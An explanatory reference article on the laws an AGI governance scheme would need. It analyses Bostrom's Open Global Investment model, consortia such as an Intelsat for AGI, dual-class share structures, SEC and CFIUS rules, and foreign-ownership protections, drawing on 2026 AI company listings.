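# The laws and norms an AGI governance scheme would need, and which existing ones could be reused

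## What an AGI scheme needs from the law

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Whoever controls such a system might gain great wealth and military power, so researchers and commentators have proposed schemes for who should own, fund, control and oversee its development. The schemes are of three types: companies open to investors worldwide, consortia of states, and national projects. Each needs some legal work before it can start.

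Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be, and the difference can have legal effects. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the term covers only systems that do nearly all such tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. The note describes this as a much higher bar than some people have in mind. Under the draft treaty at the end of the note, permanent arrangements must replace the interim ones within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on whether AGI had arrived. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "transformative AI" to mean roughly an AGI capable enough to have profound effects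 on the economy, the labour market and national security. That definition is adequate for an essay, but the same wording in a statute would leave much open to legal dispute.

### Three families of scheme

In an investment model, one or more companies develop AGI and people anywhere in the world may buy their shares. Bostrom calls his version Open Global Investment (OGI), with OGI-1 for a single leading company and OGI-N for several. The host government, where the company is legally based, regulates the company and promises not to seize it. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly matches the model. In mid-2025, when he wrote, anyone with a brokerage account could already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, and he thought large institutions in countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

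In a consortium, several states own or run the project together, usually under a treaty. The usual precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory that operates the Large Hadron Collider, and Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for the Intelsat model on the ground that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for science or war. The 2026 note develops that idea into a plan with nine founding members, in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. A project under the United Nations would be a wider consortium, which the note describes as less feasible.

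In a national project, one government owns, runs or directs the work. The model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some supporters want the United States to beat a similar Chinese project. Others have domestic reasons. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to letting oligarchs control such a dangerous technology. As far as Bostrom could tell from public information in 2025, no national government or international organisation was yet running a frontier AGI effort.

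### The legal jobs

Every type of AGI governance scheme has eight legal tasks: create the entity, fund it and allot ownership, protect the owners from seizure, decide who may take part, restrain rival projects, oversee safety, share the benefits, and settle disputes. Few proposals deal with all eight.

The scheme needs a legal entity that can sign contracts, hire staff, own computers and answer in court. Creating a company takes a routine filing, while a treaty organisation needs an agreed constitution and a government agency usually needs a law that sets out its powers. The scheme then has to settle its funding and ownership. Companies sell shares to investors, agencies get budgets from legislatures, and treaty organisations collect contributions from member states. A scheme can also take funding without giving funders control. In Forethought's plan, companies may buy equity and collect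 profits but get no votes.

Owners need some assurance against expropriation, which is when a government takes private property, either outright or through measures with the same effect, such as a punitive tax or an order that forces foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a tempting target, since it might earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs. Members of a consortium have a similar worry. Forethought's paper warns that the United States might take full control of the shared data centres once AGI exists, and proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to a kill switch, a technical safeguard where people would normally rely on law.

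An AGI scheme needs rules on which investors, member states and staff may take part. American law already provides some of these rules. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body, can block a foreign purchase of a sensitive company or attach conditions to it. In a consortium, the choice of members is a diplomatic matter. Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite its importance to the chip industry, to make China more likely to join.

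None of the ownership structures stops others from building AGI. Bostrom says this of every model he compares, including his own, and notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat. A scheme meant to hold a monopoly therefore needs separate rules to secure one. Forethought's draft treaty uses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps of a computer.

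Safety oversight currently gets the most political attention. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Three weeks later, around 400 scientists asked for a body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A government can also oversee a company from the inside. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim) mentions proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

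Kim also describes a proposal for sharing benefits, under which citizens would receive part of the AI companies' profits through publicly held, non-voting shares. Tax is the more usual way to share benefits, but Bostrom concedes that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which gives other countries a reason to prefer a consortium.

Dispute settlement gets the least attention. Shareholders can take their company to court, but a state can generally take another state to an international tribunal only if both have agreed to it. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on settling disputes. It lists enforcement among the major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, so the other members would decide the case of a member accused of breaking the rules.

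### The instruments

A handful of legal tools can do these jobs. For a project that depends on long-term promises, the important differences are whom each tool binds and who can undo it.

A company charter is the founding document a company files with the state where it incorporates. It fixes the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. It binds the company, its directors and its shareholders, who can amend it by a set procedure. It does not bind governments, so a charter clause against nationalisation would achieve nothing.

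A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, both houses of Congress must approve it and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each house override a veto. A later Congress can repeal a statute in the same way, so it could undo a statutory promise never to nationalise AGI companies. Statutes also let agencies write detailed regulations, sometimes for technologies that nobody had thought of when the statute passed. For example, *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, may not need new authority from Congress to make rules against deceptive advertising that uses AI. LawAI also warned that applying existing statutes to AI would become harder if judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The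 Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. A president can issue one overnight, and the next president can revoke it. It has to rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already grants. For example, under the Defense Production Act, the president can use an executive order to make companies fill the government's orders before their other business.

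A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. Governments negotiate and sign the text, but most large treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, which means formally consenting to be bound. An American president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have voted in favour. A treaty enters into force on the date it begins to bind the states that have ratified it, and the text often delays that date until a certain number have ratified. Years can pass between signature and entry into force.

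American presidents often avoid the Senate vote on a treaty by making an executive agreement instead. Such an agreement binds the country under international law much as a treaty does, and it rests on either a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. It is quicker to make than a treaty and often easier for a later president to leave.

Finally, a norm is a shared expectation about conduct that no court enforces. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures, which, as CNA notes, has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later. Bostrom's proposal also includes norms. He wants political leaders to pledge, when the company starts and at intervals afterwards, not to nationalise it or tax it ruinously. He would like those pledges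 written into laws and treaties, but thinks informal ones are better than nothing.

A scheme can combine these tools and add more over time. Bostrom imagines a company that starts under ordinary company law, then gains the protection of official pledges, and gets a treaty if one ever becomes politically feasible. A consortium has less choice about the order, because it doesn't exist until its member states have agreed on something.

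### Four grades of novelty

One way to compare schemes is by how far the rule needed for each legal job departs from existing laws and norms. The scale below is original to this reference.

- Grade 0 is an existing rule used as it stands. Two friends who open a bakery and register it as a company need nothing from the legislature.
- Grade 1 is an existing rule used with a waiver or a discretionary decision. A street party needs the council to close the road for an afternoon. The rule that lets the council do so is already there, but an official has to say yes.
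- Grade 2 is a new law, contract or treaty on a known pattern. A town that has never required dogs to be on a lead can copy the next town's by-law and change the names of the parks.
- Grade 3 is a rule without close precedent. Germany's order of 1916 that the whole country put its clocks forward for the summer was one at the time, though dozens of countries have since copied it and it would now count as grade 2.

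The grades apply to single rules, so one scheme will usually have several grades. Bostrom's proposal includes shares with unequal votes, which are a 0 because listed companies already issue them. It also includes a letter from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, saying that they will not recommend action over a particular departure from the rules, which is a 1. The grades do not measure political difficulty. A president might refuse to sign a waiver for investors from a country under sanctions, even though the waiver is only a 1.

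### One rating for five schemes

At least one published comparison already scores the main schemes for legal novelty. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to general readers, drew up a table of Bostrom's two models, three historical ones and the status quo, which Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, posted in October 2025. These are the rows that bear most directly on legal work and speed:

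| | OGI-1 | OGI-N | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of new regulations, norms and laws | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Time to set up | Months | Months | Years | Years | Years | None |
| Massive government funding | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Openness of incumbents to it | Medium | Medium-high | Low | Low | Low | High |
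| Rules out other projects | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The ratings are informal. Algon explains that they follow Bostrom's opinion where he gave one, and that the website's authors filled in many of the others from their own judgement. They don't mark which ratings are Bostrom's, define "Medium", or list the laws behind any entry.

Some of the entries have a visible source. The split between months and years fits Bostrom's argument that treaty arrangements would be slower and harder to establish than a company under existing law, although he doesn't say how many months his own model would take. The row on new laws is harder to reconcile with his paper. One of his main arguments for OGI is that it reuses property rights and company law that courts and investors have long tested, while a CERN for AGI would probably need a more bespoke construction. If so, the investment models should need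 less new law than the consortia, yet all of them are rated "Medium". The rating for OGI-N is also odd because Algon describes versions with several companies as not hugely different from the status quo, which is rated "Low".

The five schemes are all rated "Medium" for how much new law they need, yet two would take months and three would take years. If the ratings are right, the amount of new law cannot explain that difference. Money and politics may explain it, since the three slow schemes are also the ones that need massive government funding and that incumbent companies would resist. The rating may also be too coarse. A waiver from a stock-market regulator, a statute that creates a federal agency and a treaty that must pass through a dozen parliaments are all new legal acts, and the rating does not distinguish between them. The cases that follow examine the schemes job by job to find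 out whether the same rating covers different kinds of legal work.

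## An AGI company open to investors worldwide: company and securities law

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model starts with a company, the easiest to create of the legal entities in the AGI proposals. His example is an imaginary firm called AGI Corp, which is legally based in the United States, lists on a stock exchange and sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world. In the latest version of the paper (1.11, August 2025), he writes that he doesn't hold the idea with very high conviction and mainly wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

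He expects the approach of AGI to put great strain on any governance structure, and he thinks long-tested property law may hold up better than a scheme invented for the purpose. Wide ownership would strengthen that protection, because powerful shareholders would lose money if a government seized the company. A company would also be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation.

Bostrom also argues that a listed company would be fairer than an American government project. He measures this by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so if they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for stock ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly less unequal. The comparison is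 reasonable for profits. He also applies it to influence, where it is weaker because shares in AGI Corp might have very unequal votes.

### Votes and public purpose

AGI Corp might have three classes of shares, all with a claim on profits. A class A share would have 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be. Suppose there were 900 million of class A, 90 million of class B and 1 million of class C:

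| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Percentage of shares | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 900 million | 90.8 | 32.1 |
| B | 90 million | 10 | 900 million | 9.1 | 32.1 |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 0.1 | 35.7 |

The class C holders would have 35.7 per cent of the votes, not quite enough to run the company alone. Together with the owners of just over 40 million class B shares, they would have a majority of the votes with about 4.1 per cent of the shares. The other shareholders would be entitled to nearly 96 per cent of the profits but could be outvoted every time. Class C would lose influence if the company sold more ordinary shares; another 900 million class A shares, for example, would cut its portion of the vote to 27 per cent.

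Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate, lets a company's charter create classes of shares with almost any voting rights. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq would both accept these three classes if AGI Corp had them in place before it listed, since neither exchange limits the number of votes a share can have. Both forbid later changes that weaken the votes of existing holders of the listed shares, such as issuing a new class with extra votes. Bostrom allows for AGI Corp to be an existing company, and this rule would constrain one that is already listed. Alphabet, for example, could issue more of its existing ten-vote shares, but it couldn't add a class with 1,000 votes a share unless its exchange relaxed the rule.

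Bostrom also suggests reserving classes B and C for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. A charter can restrict who owns a class of shares, and US airlines already use their charters to limit foreigners' votes. However, the framework doesn't exist, so states would have to negotiate one first.

AGI Corp could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware has offered this form since 2013 and requires directors to balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Bostrom likes the form because it gives directors more freedom to sacrifice profit, although he notes that ordinary American boards also have considerable latitude.

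A Delaware company can give up its public purpose. Until 2020 this required two thirds of the votes, but now it requires only the board's approval and a simple majority. In the example above, the owners of 4.1 per cent of the shares could provide that majority.

Bostrom would also like the board to meet more often than usual and to have its own resources for internal oversight. Any company can write such procedures into its charter or bylaws. The exchanges' minimum standards include a majority of independent directors, but the exchanges exempt a "controlled company", where one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. A company that gave its founders special votes could therefore list with a weaker board than most.

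### Who could sue over a neglected purpose

Bostrom writes that one way other governments could influence an American AGI company is by suing it in American courts, if it were a public benefit corporation and failed to advance its mission. He lists this separately from buying shares, but under Delaware law a government would have to own shares before it could sue.

Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the company's shares can sue over the directors' balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public purpose. A government that owned no shares would therefore have no claim under these provisions, even if the company had harmed its citizens.

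The threshold is very low for a listed company. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's closing share price on its first day of trading in November 2026 as about $97.17. At that price, a government would reach the threshold with about 20,600 shares. For a private company, only the 2 per cent test applies. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would put the threshold at $25 billion.

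Such a case would be hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to strike the right balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors would rarely have to pay damages. A foreign government could get into court for $2 million, but would have little chance of changing the company's behaviour by suing.

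### Selling the shares

American law neither requires nor prevents a wide initial allocation of shares. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, the company and its banks largely decide who gets the shares. When the British government sold half of British Telecom in 1984, it deliberately favoured small investors, and about two million people bought shares.

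Reaching ordinary investors abroad takes more work. A public offer in the European Union generally needs a prospectus approved by a national regulator, and other countries have their own rules. Companies that list in New York often sell only to institutions abroad, so foreign individuals have to buy on the exchange afterwards and may pay more. Investors in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

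Before selling shares to the American public, a company must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances, its risks and how it is run. It must then report regularly. Bostrom estimates that compliance costs around $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions, which he considers relatively insignificant. He worries more about the company having to reveal its strategy to competitors and about pressure from activist investors. He imagines a company trying to explain on an earnings call that it gave up billions in profit because there was a 40 per cent chance that its models were conscious. Existing rules permit some secrecy, such as leaving classified information out of filings.

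Bostrom suggests that the SEC could use no-action letters or exemptive orders to waive rules that got in the way. In a no-action letter, SEC staff promise not to recommend enforcement, but a shareholder can still sue. An exemptive order is stronger because it removes the legal duty, but the SEC's power to issue one depends on the statute. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers regular reports, allows exemptions by order. The Securities Act of 1933, which covers the initial sale, allows this kind of exemption only by rule or regulation, so the SEC would normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments. The SEC could therefore excuse AGI Corp from some quarterly reporting with a single order, but it would need a rule or regulation to exempt the company's IPO from registration.

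Another of Bostrom's ideas is for AGI Corp to stay private while a listed holding company or closed-end fund owns a large part of it. A closed-end fund is an investment company with a fixed number of shares that people trade among themselves. If the holding company had a majority of AGI Corp's votes, ordinary company law would probably be enough. If it had a minority stake and few other assets, the Investment Company Act of 1940 would normally treat it as a fund. Shares in a registered fund must have equal votes, so the fund itself couldn't have classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share without special permission from the SEC.

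Funds like this already exist. Destiny Tech100, which listed in New York in 2024, bought stakes in private technology companies including SpaceX. A private company must start reporting publicly when a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record. A fund usually counts as one holder, unless the company knows that the arrangement exists mainly to get around the rule. A fund set up to keep AGI Corp out of the reporting system could fall under that exception.

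Bostrom's last suggestion is an overseas listing, perhaps in London or Hong Kong, or in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands for lighter disclosure. He would combine it with American depositary receipts, which trade in the United States and represent shares in foreign companies. The receipts don't fit his example, AGI Corp, because it is American and the SEC's registration form for them is only for foreign companies. An American company may sell shares abroad without registering them, but it has to keep them away from American buyers for up to a year. It would also have to report to the SEC once it had enough shareholders. Class C would be a further problem in Hong Kong, whose exchange set a limit of ten votes a share when it opened to companies with unequal votes in 2018. Singapore set the same limit.

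On the novelty scale from 0 to 3, the parts of AGI Corp come out as follows:

| Part of the plan | Grade | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 0 | File it with the state |
| Public benefit status | 0 | State the purpose in the charter |
| Unequal votes in a newly listed company | 0 | Create the classes before listing |
| New high-vote class in a company already listed | 1 | Persuade the exchange to relax its rule |
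| Wide initial allocation | 0 | Instruct the banks and file prospectuses abroad |
| Stronger board procedures | 0 | Amend the charter or bylaws |
| Disclosure | 0 | Register with the SEC |
| Relief from some regular reports | 1 | Obtain an SEC letter or order |
| Relief from registering the IPO | 2 | Obtain a new SEC rule |
| Listed owner with a majority of the votes | 0 | Set up a holding company |
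| Listed fund with unequal votes | 1 | Obtain an SEC order |
| Overseas listing with American receipts | 2 | Obtain new SEC rules for American companies |

AGI Corp could operate without anything graded 1 or 2. AISafety.info's table rated the investment models "Medium" for the amount of new law they need, but nothing on the company side of the proposal supports that rating. If the rating is right, the need for new law must come from other parts of the proposal, such as the guarantees against seizure or the measures to hold back competitors.

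### What real companies have chosen

Since Bostrom wrote, two large American AI developers have listed their shares and a third has rebuilt its structure. They have used much of the same company law, but mostly to concentrate control.

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). Its class A shares carry one vote each and its class B shares carry ten. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that Musk owned around 94 per cent of the class B shares. A filing in May showed that he held 42.5 per cent of the equity and 83.8 per cent of the votes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. Nobody else can dismiss him as chief executive.

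SpaceX also made it very hard for shareholders to sue. The company is incorporated in Texas, where the law lets it block suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 per cent of the stock. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, 3 per cent would cost more than $52 billion. Its rules also require investors to take securities claims to private arbitration and prohibit class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes this framework as novel and untested, and lawyers told Law360 that someone would certainly challenge it in court. These limits are a more radical use of company law than anything in Bostrom's example. A foreign government could have bought millions of dollars' worth of SpaceX shares and still had no practical way to take the directors to court.

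Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Newspapers called it the first frontier AI company to go public, although SpaceX already owned xAI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that the offering of 980 million shares raised $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought in another $26 billion. Based on the shares then outstanding, The Paypers put the company's market value at about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, so the offering covered roughly 7 per cent of those shares.

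Anthropic's listing took less than six months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it published the filing on 26 October. This supports Bostrom's claim that a company can move faster than a treaty. But Anthropic was already five years old and had spent years developing its unusual governance. A new company would need time to build an AI business before it had much to sell.

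Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with five classes of shares, of which only class A was for sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the class A shares together have 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters. The other 50.1 per cent belongs to a single class F share. The seven co-founders control this share through a company called Founder LLC, in which they have one vote each, though they own only about 10 per cent of Anthropic. The class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent however many class A shares the company issues, whereas Bostrom's class C would lose influence with every new sale.

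Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, has the power to choose most of the company's board. Anthropic created the trust in 2023. It holds a single class T share with no claim on profits, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can also remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

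*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. Employees hold special class E shares, which vote on limited matters and depend almost entirely on how much stock the employees have pledged to charity. Both the founders' and the employees' special shares eventually expire. After that, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly. For now, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the directors. It has used the exemption that comes with this status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

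Anthropic said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This is probably true of the combination, but the parts are familiar. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares it to the New York Times, where a family trust has long controlled the shares that elect most of the board. Existing law allowed the whole structure, so it scores 0 on the novelty scale.

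OpenAI needed permission from public officials. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. Investors in that arm had no say when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, after pressure from staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's lawyer assured worried investors that the same thing couldn't happen there.

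In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. In October 2025, after OpenAI had dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control, they agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

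Under the terms, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. These promises are stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, and state officials have an interest in enforcing them, which makes those officials better defenders of the public purpose than a foreign shareholder with $2 million of stock. The weak point is that largely the same people sit on both boards. The terms required only two of the foundation's directors to be independent of the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply.

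The process needed no new statute, so it rates a 1 on the novelty scale. It still took ten months, longer than Anthropic's listing, because two officials had discretion over the outcome. OpenAI was still private in late November 2026 and didn't plan to go public until 2027.

Bostrom suggests that class C could go to "key parties" as founder shares. In the worked example, those parties would have 35.7 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 per cent on general matters, and Musk has well over 80 per cent. Investors bought the shares anyway, so a company has little commercial reason to offer the public more influence. If wide control is an important part of the model, someone would probably have to require it.

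### Objections to selling shares now

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who once turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. At the IPO price, the Anthropic founders' stakes are worth nearly $150 billion. According to a summary on LessWrong, Bostrom replies that it might be bad to punish people retroactively for following the existing system's incentives. He adds that governments could raise taxes on very large gains without abandoning the model, as long as the rates didn't approach 100 per cent.

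In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed, an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, called on Congress to suspend public offerings by frontier AI developers until the government has more power over the technology. It proposed that the next Congress require a federal licence for any such offering. The licence would require independent testing before deployment and insurance against plausible harms. It would also create a power to pause training, which no commercial contract could override.

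The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Governments grant this protection assuming that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with any harm the company does to others. But nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the law has to prevent it. The SEC can delay an offering over poor disclosure, but it can't refuse one because the business is dangerous.

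Congress has passed similar laws before. The article's examples are railroads and electric utilities, which have needed official approval to issue securities, and nuclear power, which Congress opened to private companies in 1954 only under federal licence. The proposal would therefore score 2 on the novelty scale.

Bostrom can answer part of this objection well, because his model already includes government regulation, and the United States could still ban a dangerous product or shut down development after the shares had been sold. Blocking the sale wouldn't necessarily slow development. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion without a public offering, according to thezvi, and still had most of it. A ban on public sales might only have reserved the profits for existing owners and large private investors.

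Shareholders' political influence is the harder problem for Bostrom. According to the article, once tens of millions of households own AI shares through pension and index funds, they will oppose any proposal to slow development. A long pause would also be very expensive for Anthropic's owners, because the company had at least $518 billion in computing commitments over the coming decade, most of which it reportedly couldn't cancel.

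Bostrom wants influential people to own shares because they would resist a government that tried to take the company. They would have much the same financial reason to resist a government that tried to pause the company's work, and he has conceded that a pause would fit better with a different proposal. Households already own shares in Alphabet and Meta, so some of this opposition would exist without any new listings. But if a long pause in AGI development turned out to be necessary, every additional shareholder would make it harder to get one through Congress.

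## Protecting foreign shareholders from seizure

Foreigners have little reason to buy shares in AGI Corp if they expect the American government to take those shares once the company succeeds. Ordinary companies face some risk of seizure too, but a government would have the most reason to seize an AGI company just when its shares became most valuable.

Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if the company builds AGI and $50 if it doesn't, and the chance of success is 10 per cent. An American who expects no seizure would value the share at $145. A foreigner who expects the government to take foreign-held shares in half of the successful cases, and to pay only the old price of $145, would value it at about $102. Americans would therefore outbid foreigners, and the company would end up mostly in American hands even if anyone in the world could buy its shares.

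The political benefits would disappear too. Bostrom hopes that rival powers would race less desperately if they owned part of the leading company, but this works only if they are confident beforehand that they will keep their shares.

### Who may buy

American law already restricts some foreign purchases, mainly through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Department chairs. Under the department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), CFIUS can review any takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller investments, as the department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) explains. These include stakes in developers of critical technologies that give the investor a board seat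 or access to technical secrets.

The definition of control in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sets no fixed percentage of votes. It covers any means of deciding important matters, including contracts and informal arrangements to act together. A purely passive investor who buys up to 10 per cent of the votes doesn't gain control under this definition, so ordinary people abroad could buy AGI Corp's shares through a broker without seeking clearance. A government that wanted 20 per cent of the votes would be wise to get clearance first.

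A CFIUS review can take 90 days or slightly longer, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. CFIUS can also demand conditions. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a golden share with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. If investors never ask for clearance, CFIUS can act years later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 and had to sell it in 2020. Clearance normally prevents this, unless the investor gave false information or breaks the conditions. Applying to CFIUS is therefore one of the few existing protections against a forced sale for a large foreign shareholder.

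Investors under sanctions would need a licence from the US Treasury, and Bostrom accepts that the purest version of his model would require special waivers for them. Rules for granting licences already exist, but foreign governments also know that sanctions can put an owner's assets at risk. The United States froze Russian central bank assets in 2022, and two years later Congress authorised the president to confiscate Russian state property held in the United States.

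A company that needs access to classified information must also satisfy the Defense Department that foreign owners can't get at it or influence the classified work. BAE Systems, a British company, owns a large American defence contractor under an agreement that puts American citizens with security clearances on the subsidiary's board and restricts what the parent may see. As Bostrom notes, such arrangements can also cap foreign ownership or limit foreigners' votes. AGI Corp could probably sell shares to foreigners and still work for the military, but those shareholders would have less influence over the company's most important work.

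### A 20 per cent cap for each country

Bostrom suggests that any one foreign country, including its government and citizens, might own up to about 20 per cent of AGI Corp. American law has ownership limits of similar size, but most of them count foreigners differently:

| Rule | Limit | Whose holdings count |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's proposal | About 20% of the company | Each country separately |
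| Airlines | 25% of the votes | All foreigners together |
| Broadcasters | 20% of the licence holder, or 25% of its parent company | All foreigners together |
| 2024 law on foreign-controlled apps | A stake of 20% triggers the law | Investors from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |

The airline rule requires Americans to hold at least three quarters of the votes, two thirds of the board seats and the presidency. The broadcasting rule is more flexible, since the Federal Communications Commission can allow foreigners to own more of a parent company. Bostrom's cap would allow far more foreign ownership than either, because five foreign countries with 20 per cent each could own all of AGI Corp.

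The 2024 law is closer to his idea because it singles out countries. Congress passed it to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business, but it also lets the president act against some other popular apps that investors from the four countries control. If AGI Corp's chatbot fell under this law, a Chinese stake of exactly 20 per cent would be enough to put it at risk of a ban.

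A cap on shares alone would also fail to limit control. In the example with three classes of AGI Corp shares, a country that bought 20 per cent of all the shares would have about 7 per cent of the votes if it bought only class A, but about 72 per cent if it bought all of class B and class C and made up the rest with class A. The rule would need separate limits on shares and votes.

AGI Corp could write both limits into its charter before listing. Under Delaware law, a restriction adopted later doesn't bind existing shares unless their holders agree to it. An already listed company would therefore find it much harder to impose the cap, and might need Congress to impose it by statute.

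Someone would also have to find out who owned the shares. For most listed American shares, the company's register shows only Cede & Co., the nominee of a central depository. Brokers know their customers, but a customer may be a fund that holds shares for thousands of other people. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares must disclose the holding publicly. This would reveal a large sovereign wealth fund's stake, but not the stakes of a hundred thousand small investors from the same country.

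Brokers for shareholders in American shipping companies and broadcasters can put foreign-owned shares into a separate account at the depository, so the company can see how much of its stock foreigners own. AGI Corp would also need brokers to record each owner's country. It could copy British law, which lets a public company demand to know who has an interest in its shares and ask a court to suspend the rights of those who don't answer.

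The harder problem is deciding which country an investor belongs to. A Luxembourg fund might have Chinese, Saudi and German clients, and a state could buy shares through a subsidiary in another country. Derivatives can also give an investor the profits from a share they don't own. The cap would therefore work badly against a government that wanted to hide a large purchase, though reasonably well against one made openly.

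### What the Constitution protects

Bostrom relies most on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause also protects foreigners. In 1931, the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the United States had requisitioned during the First World War. Citizens of an enemy country in wartime don't have the same protection. Bostrom also counts foreign states as protected owners, but this is less certain. Federal appeals courts have held that a foreign state isn't a "person" with a constitutional right to due process, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether the Takings Clause protects foreign states.

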